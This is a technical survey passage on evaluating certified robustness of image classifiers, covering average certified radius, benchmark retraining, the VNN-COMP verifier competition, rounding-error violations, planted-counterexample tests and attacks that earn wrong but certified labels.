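### Why easy images dominate the average

The certified radius grows fastest for images the classifier already classifies reliably. If p is the share of an image's noisy copies that the classifier labels correctly, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An image with p below one half adds nothing to the average certified radius (ACR), so raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the ACR unchanged.

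Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a high ACR favour easy images. They measured how strongly each image affected the network's parameters during training. Easy images (p above one half) had 0.45 times the effect of difficult ones in ordinary training on noisy images, but 4.28 times the effect with CAT-RS.

They then tested whether neglecting difficult images would be enough to set a record. They started with ordinary training on noisy images and made three changes:

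- Partway through training, they discarded images with a low p. At σ = 1 the threshold was 0.4, which removed 42% of the CIFAR-10 training set.
- They showed the remaining images more often the larger their approximate certified radius was.
- They searched for noise that the network still got wrong and trained on that.

The method achieved the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, without training for robustness on the full range of images. At σ = 1 it clearly led CAT-RS (0.844 against 0.815). At σ = 0.25 it led by only 0.564 to 0.562, and the average over three training runs was 0.561, so that lead may be due to chance. On ImageNet, the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best competing method's gain over ordinary noisy training.

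Earlier methods did make progress at large radii. At radius 2.0, CAT-RS certifies 19.3% of images, compared with 6.0% for training on noisy images. But a higher ACR alone does not show that a method is better at every radius, though many papers have treated it as if it did. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them used a customised base model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of these ten reported ACR, and seven made the claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

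### Alternatives to the average

If the certification budget and α are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the highest certified accuracy that any σ achieves at each radius. This suits a comparison of training methods, but a developer choosing one classifier to deploy still needs a separate curve for each σ.

If budgets differ, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test images, estimated from about 100,000 copies of each. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for another budget without running the network. For example, with 100 copies per image and α = 0.01, an image needs a p of about 0.81 to be certified at a radius of 0.5 when σ = 1. With their classifier, 31.6% of the images reach that threshold, so this is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% at the full budget.

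By this standard, one classifier is better than another only if, for every value of p from 0.5 to 1, more of its images reach that value. In many pairs, neither classifier is better overall, so the evaluator has to decide which radii matter.

### Retraining old methods under common settings

Even with a better summary, a comparison is unfair if one method had better training settings than the other. Researchers often copy older methods' results from earlier papers, even when the verifier or time limit was different, because repeating the experiments takes a lot of computation. For their benchmark CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues retrained six methods for ℓ∞ certificates, using the same network design, verifier and time limit for each. They also tuned each method's settings and corrected errors in earlier code for batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using averages over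 the current batch of images.

Certified accuracy exceeded the published figure in 26 of 30 comparisons (six methods, each in five combinations of dataset and radius). The next table shows how the lead of MTL-IBP, a recent method, over the much simpler IBP changed, in percentage points of certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Published lead | Lead in CTBENCH | Lead averaged over three training runs |
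|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 |

With better-tuned baselines, the newer method's lead on MNIST and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the variation between training runs. At the two small radii on colour images, it keeps at least four fifths of its original lead. The newer method is therefore clearly better at those two radii, but its apparent advantage elsewhere came mostly from poorly tuned baselines.

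Tuning a defence's settings may improve its results more than correcting its code. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the published accuracy for IBP was 93.10%. The corrected code gave 93.18% with the original settings and 93.80% after tuning. Mao and colleagues warn that the two effects cannot always be separated, because the corrected code also allows settings that did not work before.

CTBENCH reports a single training run with a fixed random seed, while the published figures are the best of three runs, which makes CTBENCH's improvements look smaller. But Mao and colleagues chose the settings based on performance on the test images, which makes CTBENCH's scores look better.

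### Why the SoK benchmark is out of date

*SoK*, a survey by Li and colleagues, was the first benchmark of certified robustness and covered both deterministic and randomised methods. Mao and colleagues call it outdated because later methods have far surpassed its best results. *SoK* lists a best certified accuracy of 89% for MNIST at 0.3 and 51% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while the best results in CTBENCH are 93.95% and 64.41%.

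Comparing a new defence with old baselines overstates its strength. A defence that scores 54% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 would be three points above the best result in the SoK survey but two points below plain IBP with good settings. The survey's explanations of the methods are still useful, but its scores are no longer a suitable baseline.

### One setting per method is not enough

Each of these training methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A ranking based on a single setting per method partly reflects the trade-off each author chose. Kaulen and colleagues therefore tried 300 configurations per method for each dataset and radius. They kept those that no other configuration of the same method beat on both measures, a set known as the Pareto front.

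The fronts cross in several places. At the small radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, SABR does best when clean accuracy is the priority, and MTL-IBP does best when certified accuracy is. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the older methods IBP and CROWN-IBP certify the most images among networks with high clean accuracy. Someone comparing only one setting per method could honestly have named any of several methods the best. Tuning also raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 to almost six points above the best published result.

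### The verifier can reverse the order

Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks with three methods of proof, from the fastest to the most thorough. The table shows certified accuracy at 2/255.

| Network trained with | Simple intervals | Tighter linear bounds (CROWN-IBP) | Complete verifier (MN-BaB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
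| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The network with the best result under the complete verifier has almost no certified accuracy with simple intervals. A fast verifier therefore favours networks trained for fast verification. It may be the right test for a system that must certify every input as it arrives, but the paper has to say so. The choice between complete verifiers matters much less. MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at this radius.

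Thorough verification takes a long time. On one GPU, Mao and colleagues took about 3 hours to train the IBP network and 36 hours to certify it. The MTL-IBP network took 10 hours to train and 75 hours to certify.

### How many images are enough

Certified accuracy on a random sample of n images has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n ),

where a is the certified accuracy. At an accuracy of 50%:

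| Images certified | Margin for one defence | Margin for the difference between two defences on separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.4 points |

Testing both defences on the same images gives a much more precise comparison, because only the images on which they differ affect the result. Suppose that, out of 500 images, defence A alone certifies 30 and defence B alone certifies 15. A leads by three points. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(45 − 15²/500) / 500, or about 2.6 points, so the lead is probably real.

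Comparing two defences image by image works best if they tend to fail on the same images, as certified networks do. In CTBENCH, all six networks trained for 2/255 on CIFAR-10 certified 4,311 of the same test images. Mao and colleagues would expect only 507 if the networks failed independently. Authors should therefore publish the certified radius of every test image, so that later researchers can make this comparison with their own results.

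The margin covers only the choice of test images. Retraining the same method with another random seed gives a different network, and for IBP at 2/255 the standard deviation between runs was 0.68 points. A lead of half a point can therefore disappear after retraining, even if both evaluations used the whole test set.

### What VNN-COMP keeps equal

The annual competition VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, is a model for comparing methods at equal cost. It compares verifiers, the programs that search for a proof or a counterexample, on the same networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition.

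The organisers supply every network in ONNX format and every property to be proved in VNN-LIB format. They run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chooses one of three machines. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and one GPU each. Every task has a time limit, which the organisers adjust for the time a tool needs to start.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. The best tool on each benchmark then receives a score of 100, and the others receive proportional scores. This scaling prevents a set of 1,080 sentence-classification tasks, almost a third of the main track, from deciding the result.

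In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and the ninth.

| Tool | Score | Tasks solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
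| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs a standard attack and then a quick bound calculation. It still solved 46% of the tasks, so a large part of the competition does little to separate the leading tools.

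### What VNN-COMP leaves out

The competition ranks verifiers rather than defences. Clean accuracy does not affect the score, and the tasks use networks that are already trained, so the results do not measure robustness to poisoned training data.

The share of tasks solved also differs from certified accuracy, because several benchmarks exclude images that were too easy. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, leaves out every image that a simple verifier could certify. Since 2025 the organisers have given no bonus for speed within the time limit.

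Teams can still tune their tools to particular benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing this tuning in future editions. Many entrants also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the main track, which may favour its tool, though rival teams proposed others.

A comparison of defences also needs a time limit and a count of undecided images, as one new benchmark shows. Its designer, a member of the organising team, trained two CIFAR-10 networks for a radius of 2/255 and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image.

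| Network | Certified | Undecided | Possible range of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network has almost six points higher certified accuracy, but the wider network may be more robust. A longer time limit or a faster verifier could give the wider network the higher score without any change to either network.

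Mao and colleagues suspect that papers on randomised smoothing have similar problems, because those papers differ in network design, training, settings and noise. They suggest a common benchmark for that field too.

### A reporting checklist

The checklist covers evasion and poisoning defences. If two papers differ on any item, the evaluator should rerun one method or adjust for the difference before ranking them.

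| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and unit | Every change the attacker may make, and what counts as one change | Bagging counts an altered training image once, Deep Partition Aggregation twice |
| Full curve | Certified accuracy at every radius, as numbers and not only as a plot | Medians and averages hide where curves cross |
| Clean accuracy | The figure for the same classifier and settings as the curve | A defence can gain certified accuracy by giving up clean accuracy |
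| Test subset | The number of images, how the authors chose them, and the radius of each one | A sample of 100 images leaves a margin of about ten points |
| Certification budget | Random samples per prediction, or the verifier and its time limit, with the share left undecided | A small budget can turn a robust prediction into an uncertified one |
| Failure probability α | Its value, and whether it applies to one image or the whole test set | A larger α gives larger radii from the same votes |
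| Tuning data | The images used to choose settings, and the number of settings tried for each method | Tuning on test images inflates scores, and unequal tuning distorts rankings |
| Extra training data | All additional data, including the data behind any pre-trained network | Extra data can raise accuracy, and a poisoning certificate may not cover it |
| Number of models trained | The total, including repeated runs and models averaged before the vote | Finite aggregation trained 1,600 models where its predecessor trained 50 |
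| Time | Training and certification time separately, with the hardware | A method may be cheap to train and expensive to certify, or the reverse |

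## Checking that certificates hold and how loose they are

A paper can report every item on the checklist and still contain false certificates. A bug or rounding error may make a program certify too large a radius, and some recent methods replace part of the proof with an approximation. A certificate can also be valid but loose, with a radius far smaller than the change an attacker would need. Attacks can help detect false certificates by finding harmful changes inside the certified radius, and harmful changes found not far outside it show that the certificate is not very loose.

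### Rounding errors

Robustness proofs assume real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits, usually 7 or 16. Each rounding step can push the computed radius slightly above the true one.

Suppose a classifier outputs "A" if the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive. The input (2, 2) has a score of 3, so its distance to the decision boundary is 3/√2 ≈ 2.1213. A program that rounds every step to three decimals would use 1.414 for √2 and certify a radius of 2.122. Moving the input 2.1215 straight towards the boundary would change the prediction, even though the certificate says it can't.

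In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such violations by moving an input towards the decision boundary by the certified distance, then trying many neighbouring floating-point values. Their lenient test counts a harmful change if its computed length is within the computed radius, while their strict test counts it only if an upper bound on its true length is within the radius.

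| Certified classifier | Violations, lenient test | Violations, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for two MNIST digits, worst of 45 pairs | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| MNIST network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | not tested |

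For the networks, Jin and colleagues first found a harmful change, then asked the verifier to certify the network at exactly that distance. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 distances. Some of these errors may come from its solver's tolerances, since solvers usually accept tiny violations of their constraints.

The percentages show how often a violation exists, not how large it is. For one digit, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the harmful change had a length of 333.6087764918924. An error in the 13th decimal place has no visible effect on a certified accuracy curve. But Jin and colleagues also built an extreme example, with input values of 3.3 billion, in which the radius was wrong by up to about 1,000. Subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius therefore does not reliably fix the problem.

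Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic instead, which replaces each number with a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up. In the example, √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415, so the distance lies between 2.120 and 2.122, and the program certifies a radius of 2.120. They prove that the lower limit is a valid radius if the original formula is valid and every step in it has an interval version. The method eliminated violations on random linear classifiers in both tests, but they did not try it on neural network verifiers.

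### What 8-bit images change

Ordinary image files store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the squared length of any change between two such images is also a whole number. A system that accepts only these images therefore blocks most of these attacks. In the digit example, the squared radius is about 111,294.82, and the longest change that fits inside the radius has a squared length of 111,294. The length of that change is 0.0012 less than the radius, a margin about ten billion times the rounding error.

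The protection disappears if an attacker can submit fractional values directly. It also does not cover rounding inside the certification procedure. When a program adds Gaussian noise to an image, the last digits of the result can reveal the original image, and the smoothing proof does not account for this. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* constructs a classifier that the usual procedure certifies to a radius of 1.26, although a change of length 0.8 alters its prediction. It also gives a corrected procedure that is about as fast and certifies about as much on ordinary classifiers.

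### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Bugs can do more damage than rounding errors, and they are hard to notice when one verifier certifies a difficult case that no other tool can decide. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou certified every case in a set of vision transformers, and no competitor could refute any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

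Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built test cases with known answers. They trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point near the edge of each tested region and to resist attacks elsewhere. The training kept the margin of error at the chosen points small to make them hard to find. They then discarded every case in which a strong attack found a harmful change, using attacks including AutoAttack and a gradient search with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and any certificate for one of these cases is false.

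| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | False certificates, α,β-CROWN | False certificates, NeuralSAT | False certificates, Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 6 or 9 | 3 or 9 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanh activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Two vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the result depended on how the verifier split the problem into cases. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library they share. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library treated the step from one window to the next as always equal to the window's width. For networks where the two differ, it produced wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's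 errors remains unknown.

Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Passing the benchmark is also weak evidence if a tool certifies little, since a verifier that always ran out of time would pass. PyRAT issued no false certificates, but on the simplest convolutional networks it certified only 25% of the ordinary cases, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

VNN-COMP now includes a version of SoundnessBench and a second set with known answers, which encodes 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic problems as networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier editions let a counterexample slightly exceed the stated limits, so a correct proof and a supposed counterexample could both count as right. Since the 2026 edition, the input must stay exactly within its limits. The organisers run it through a fixed version of the software, and if the output misses the required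 condition by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points but the result cannot count against another tool's proof.

The competition's count of incorrect results includes missing counterexamples, so it is not a count of false proofs. The tool Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer reports a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

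### How many false certificates to expect

Even if the software is correct, each randomised certificate is false with probability up to α, so n images produce at most nα false certificates on average. The next table applies this to 10,000 test images. The last column assumes that every certificate fails independently with the full probability α.

| α per image | Expected false certificates, at most | Chance of at least one |
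|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Levine and Feizi) | 500 | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 (Cohen and colleagues) | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 (Hammoudeh and Lowd, for ablation) | 1 | 63% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

With α = 0.001 and independent samples, the chance of more than 21 false certificates is below 0.1%. An evaluator can therefore subtract 0.21 percentage points from the certified accuracy to get a figure that holds for the whole test set with 99.9% confidence.

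Having that much confidence that no certificate is false requires the setting in the last row of the table, which reduces the certified radii only slightly. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the largest radius that smoothing can certify falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. An image whose top class gets 90% of the votes loses about 1% of its radius.

These figures overstate how many predictions an attacker could change. If a sample exaggerates the top label's share, the computed radius is larger than the proof allows. The classifier may still be robust at that radius, because the proof assumes the worst possible base classifier.

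Sampling noise can also make attacks on smoothed classifiers appear to succeed. On MNIST zeros and ones, Jin and colleagues report violations for up to 21.11% of certified images with 100 noisy copies per vote, although α was 0.001. They tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a success if any vote returned a different label. If the correct label's true share is 52%, a vote of 100 copies returns the wrong label nearly a third of the time, so at least one of 1,000 attempts almost certainly will. With 10,000 copies, the highest rate fell to 4.79%, which suggests that much of the effect was noise. An evaluator who finds an apparent violation should classify that input again with a large, fresh sample before calling the certificate false.

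### Proved bounds, estimates and averages

Some methods described as certificates do not guarantee anything about a particular prediction. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the thousands of network runs that smoothing needs with a single run and a linear approximation, which estimates how noise would affect the class scores. It then converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities and draws 100,000 samples from it. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

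The confidence bound covers only this last step. It bounds how often the top label wins among draws from the Dirichlet distribution, while the smoothing proof requires a bound on how often it wins among noisy images. Taking more draws does not reduce the difference between these two frequencies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* proves a bound on the error from switching to a Dirichlet distribution, but the bound contains an unknown constant and the method does not subtract the error from the radius. The paper gives no bound on the error from the linear approximation. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, so the approximation has to hold far from the image.

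The paper calls its guarantees formal, but the radii are estimates, and its own results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certifies 8.4% of images at radius 0, and the new method certifies 85.4%. Both figures should be the share of images for which the network assigns the correct label to more than half of the noisy copies. Ordinary smoothing counts those labels directly and misses only near-ties. If both rows come from the same network, the new method's bound must be wrong for about three quarters of the test images.

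Proxy certificates do have a proof, but it covers an average. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the certification work with a cheap test, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on calibration images from the same source as the future inputs. For any attack within the chosen radius, the guarantee is

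P(the attack changes the prediction and the test approves the attacked image) ≤ α,

where the probability is an average over clean images, calibration sets and random noise. On ImageNet, with α = 0.05 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of images, while smoothing certified 70.1%. It needed one network run per image instead of 1,950, not counting the 50 runs that both methods used to choose the label.

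To allow for attacks, the threshold has to be stricter than α suggests. In the version that uses one noisy copy of each calibration image, the rate of mistaken approvals, with one extra mistake added as a precaution, must not exceed

Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ).

For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7%. At r = 1.0, it would be 0.013%, and with fewer than about 7,500 calibration images the extra mistake alone would exceed it. The method is therefore much better suited to small radii.

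The 5% limit is a share of all images, so if the test approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong. The guarantee would also still hold if every image from 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes failed. Zargarbashi and colleagues also point out that the error rate for a particular calibration set can exceed α. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which clean image to start from, whereas α in ordinary smoothing holds for every image.

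| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Bound propagation with correct rounding | No change within the radius alters this prediction |
| Randomised smoothing | The same, except with probability at most α for each image |
| Proxy certificates | On average over images, attacks cause at most a share α of mistaken approvals |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | Nothing about the network, because the bound describes an approximation |

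Results in verification competitions also mix proofs with estimates. The tool SobolBox sometimes searches sampled inputs, finds no violation, and reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Between 8 and 31 pixels

Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation certifies robustness to a median of eight changed pixels on MNIST, but the attacks they tried had to change a median of 31. The true median number of pixels needed to change a prediction therefore lies between nine and 31.

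Part of this gap comes from the proof, which cannot certify more than 11 pixels at the setting with the best median. Even the tighter analysis by Jia and colleagues reached a median of only ten pixels.

The attack may account for much of the rest. There are more than 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 31 of 784 pixels, and an attacker can only estimate the effect of each choice from random votes. A better search might succeed with 20 pixels. Strong attacks missed all 206 hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench, which shows that a failed attack can be very misleading. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the counterexamples averaged only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the decision boundary in ℓ∞ distance. But they trained those networks to hide counterexamples, so attacks on ordinary networks may measure robustness more accurately.

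The gap can also be small. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10, it was under one percentage point at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Evaluators should therefore measure the gap for each defence and radius instead of assuming all certificates are equally loose.

### Why poisoning attacks are poor measuring tools

A poisoning attack gives an upper bound on robustness only for the training procedure it was tested on. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images against an ordinary network, but this does not show how many would defeat Deep Partition Aggregation, whose certified median is nine with 50 models.

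Finding an upper bound for that defence would require retraining. Ten inserted images can affect ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 models, and retraining those ten takes about 15 minutes. Trying one attack on each of the 10,000 test images would therefore take about 100 days on one processor. An attack on a test image can try thousands of changes in 15 minutes, so researchers usually search far less thoroughly for poisoned training sets than for altered test images.

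The success of poisoning attacks also depends on training details the attacker may not know. *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested several published attacks under the same conditions, because the original papers had used different ones. Success depended strongly on the setup, including the network design, the training algorithm, and whether training used randomly shifted or flipped images. Some attacks that had worked well in their original setting were much weaker in a more realistic one.

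A low success rate on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model is robust, because an attack designed for that training procedure may do better. Mehra and colleagues' attack on noise-trained networks, for example, succeeded where an ordinary one had failed. An evaluator who uses an attack to measure a gap should design it with full knowledge of the defence, including the rule that divides the data and the random seeds, because the certificate already assumes an attacker with that knowledge.

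More recent work has narrowed the gap between attacks and certificates, mainly by improving the proofs. With ten models, counting votes can certify robustness to at most five flipped labels, while EnsembleCert certifies a median of 219 for idealised networks. Attacks and certificates still match exactly only on tiny problems such as Halfmoons.

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that a poisoned image can always switch a vote. An evaluator could also test directly how pessimistic this assumption is by adding the most harmful image that an attack can find to one partition, retraining the model trained on it, and recording how often its vote changes. Each trial retrains only one model, which takes about a minute and a half on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions.

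## What a certificate says about an input in use

In a benchmark, the evaluator starts with a clean image and its true label, and measures how large a perturbation an attacker would need to change the prediction. The operator of a deployed system doesn't have the true label, and someone may already have altered the image. The classifier returns a label and perhaps a radius, but even a valid and tight certificate supports a weaker conclusion than it would in a benchmark.

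### What the operator can conclude

Suppose the classifier returns label c for an incoming image z, with certified radius r. It would then return c for every image closer to z than r. If an attacker made z by changing a clean image x by less than r, the classifier would therefore have given x the same label. So the operator knows that either any alteration left the label unchanged or the attacker changed the image by at least r. The certificate does not show which, and in the first case c may still be wrong.

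For example, a one-dimensional classifier might return A for negative inputs and B for positive ones. A clean input at −0.5 has a certified radius of 0.5. An attacker who moves it by 1.5, to 1.0, gets the label B with a larger radius of 1.0, and this certificate is just as valid as the first.

A certified radius shows that a prediction is stable, but not whether the prediction is correct or the input is clean. The radius may be the distance from a clean image to an attacked one, from an attacked image to another wrong class, or from an attacked image back to a clean one. Cullen and colleagues therefore argue against treating certificates as security.

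The problem doesn't show up in benchmark results because certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, and identifying those requires the true labels. In the ten-image example used earlier to define certified accuracy, six images have a radius of at least 5, but the classifier mislabels one of them (image I), so certified accuracy at that radius is 50%. Without those labels, an operator would see six certified answers and no sign that one is wrong. Evaluators could easily report the share of certified answers that are wrong, since they already have the data, but it would describe only clean inputs that resemble the test set.

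### Attacked images with large certificates

Attackers can produce such wrong but certified answers on purpose. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large changes to images while keeping them natural-looking. For every validation image on which a smoothed classifier did not abstain, they found a change that made the classifier give a wrong label with a certificate. The table compares the average certified ℓ2 radii.

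| Dataset | Noise σ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this holds only at the lowest noise level. They tried just ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

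Deterministic certificates did no better. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, eight large CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP gave a correct, certified label to 29% of clean images on average and a wrong, certified label to 33% of attacked ones. At 2/255, the shares were 46% and 50%, although the paper's text gives the second as roughly 15%, which does not match its table. An operator who accepted only certified predictions would therefore have accepted wrong labels for a third to a half of the attacked images.

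Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, showed that smaller changes can also produce a wrong label with a large certified radius. In two ImageNet examples, the clean images had radii of 0.40 and 0.58. After changes of ℓ2 length 4 and 6, both received a wrong label with a radius of 1.23. The older attack needed changes of about 13 on the same images. With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, 1.23 is the largest radius that sampling allows, so every copy apparently received the same wrong label. A change of length 4 spread evenly over a photograph would alter each colour value by less than three brightness levels, though this attack concentrates the change on the regions that most affect the classifier's output.

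Vo and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images for each classifier and noise level. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, their attack obtained a certificate for a wrong class chosen in advance in over 80% of cases, compared with just over 20% for the older attack. Their success rates are higher when no class is chosen, but the definition in their appendix counts as a success any image not certified for its original label, which would include abstentions. A defence that first removes noise with a diffusion model resisted best. When paid online workers were asked which attack's images looked more natural, between 58% and 74% chose the new one, but this does not show that a person would miss the change.

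Neither team found a false certificate. In every case, the attacker changed the image by more than the certified radius. The threat model excludes such changes, but a real attacker can make them.

### Whether to publish certificates

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, based on an experiment in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). While the prediction is still correct, the attacker can use the certified radius to work out how far the next step must go to have any chance of success. Once the prediction is wrong, the attacker can use the certificate for the wrong label to work out how far to move back towards the original image while keeping that label. If the wrong label appears at a distance of 1.5 from the original with a radius of 0.4, the attacker can reduce the change to just over 1.1 without further testing.

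The table compares this attack with PGD, a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps. The classifiers use smoothing with σ = 0.5, and the medians include only successful attacks.

| Dataset | Success, PGD | Median ℓ2 change, PGD | Success, with certificates | Median ℓ2 change, with certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91% | 2.17 | 90% | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 0.92 | 91% | 0.83 |
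| ImageNet | 82% | 2.05 | 63% | 1.14 |

Using certificates reduced the attack's median change to an image by 7% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, and cut the time per image to about a quarter or less. The reduction on ImageNet looks much larger, but the attack succeeded on fewer images there, and those may have been the easier ones.

The experiment supports the claim that certificates are useful to an attacker, but the gain is modest, and no successful change falls within the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, successful changes were typically 56% longer than the radius. The attacker also needs the model's gradients and at least a rough value for σ, and anyone with that much access can usually calculate the certificates themselves. Cullen, Liu and colleagues advise developers to release only the predicted class, since the vote shares and σ are enough to reconstruct a certificate, but they leave the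 effectiveness of this measure to future work.

Withholding radii from users of a public system is still sensible, because doing so has little downside and users could mistake a radius for confidence in the label. Radii for benchmark images can be published, because researchers need them to compare defences. A list of radii for public test images would help the attack little, since the attack needs a certificate at every point it passes through.

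### What a partial guarantee is worth

Cullen and colleagues discuss the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. They accept that a prediction stays constant against attackers who keep within the certified norm and radius. The value of that guarantee depends on whether anything forces attackers to stay within those limits.

Someone who uploads an image file can change it as much as they like. They have a reason to stay within an ℓ2 radius only if a person or another program would notice a larger change, and the attacks by Ghiasi, Vo and their colleagues suggest that this chance of detection is a weak safeguard. A threat model based on the attacker's access is more realistic. An attacker who has taken over three sensors controls three columns of a table, and a contributor who supplied nine training images can poison at most nine. A certificate that covers that many changes rules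 out the attack.

Certificates also cover accidental changes to an input. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers changes of up to two brightness levels in each value, such as those caused by a file format or camera.

Cullen and colleagues are therefore right that a certificate should never count as evidence that an input from a stranger is trustworthy. Their argument is much weaker where the operator can limit what an attacker can alter.

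### When the radius reaches another digit

Beyond a certain radius, the certified region includes images that show something different from the original, and the certificate guarantees that the classifier will give them the wrong label. Increasing the radius therefore does not fully solve the problem, although it forces an attacker to move the image further.

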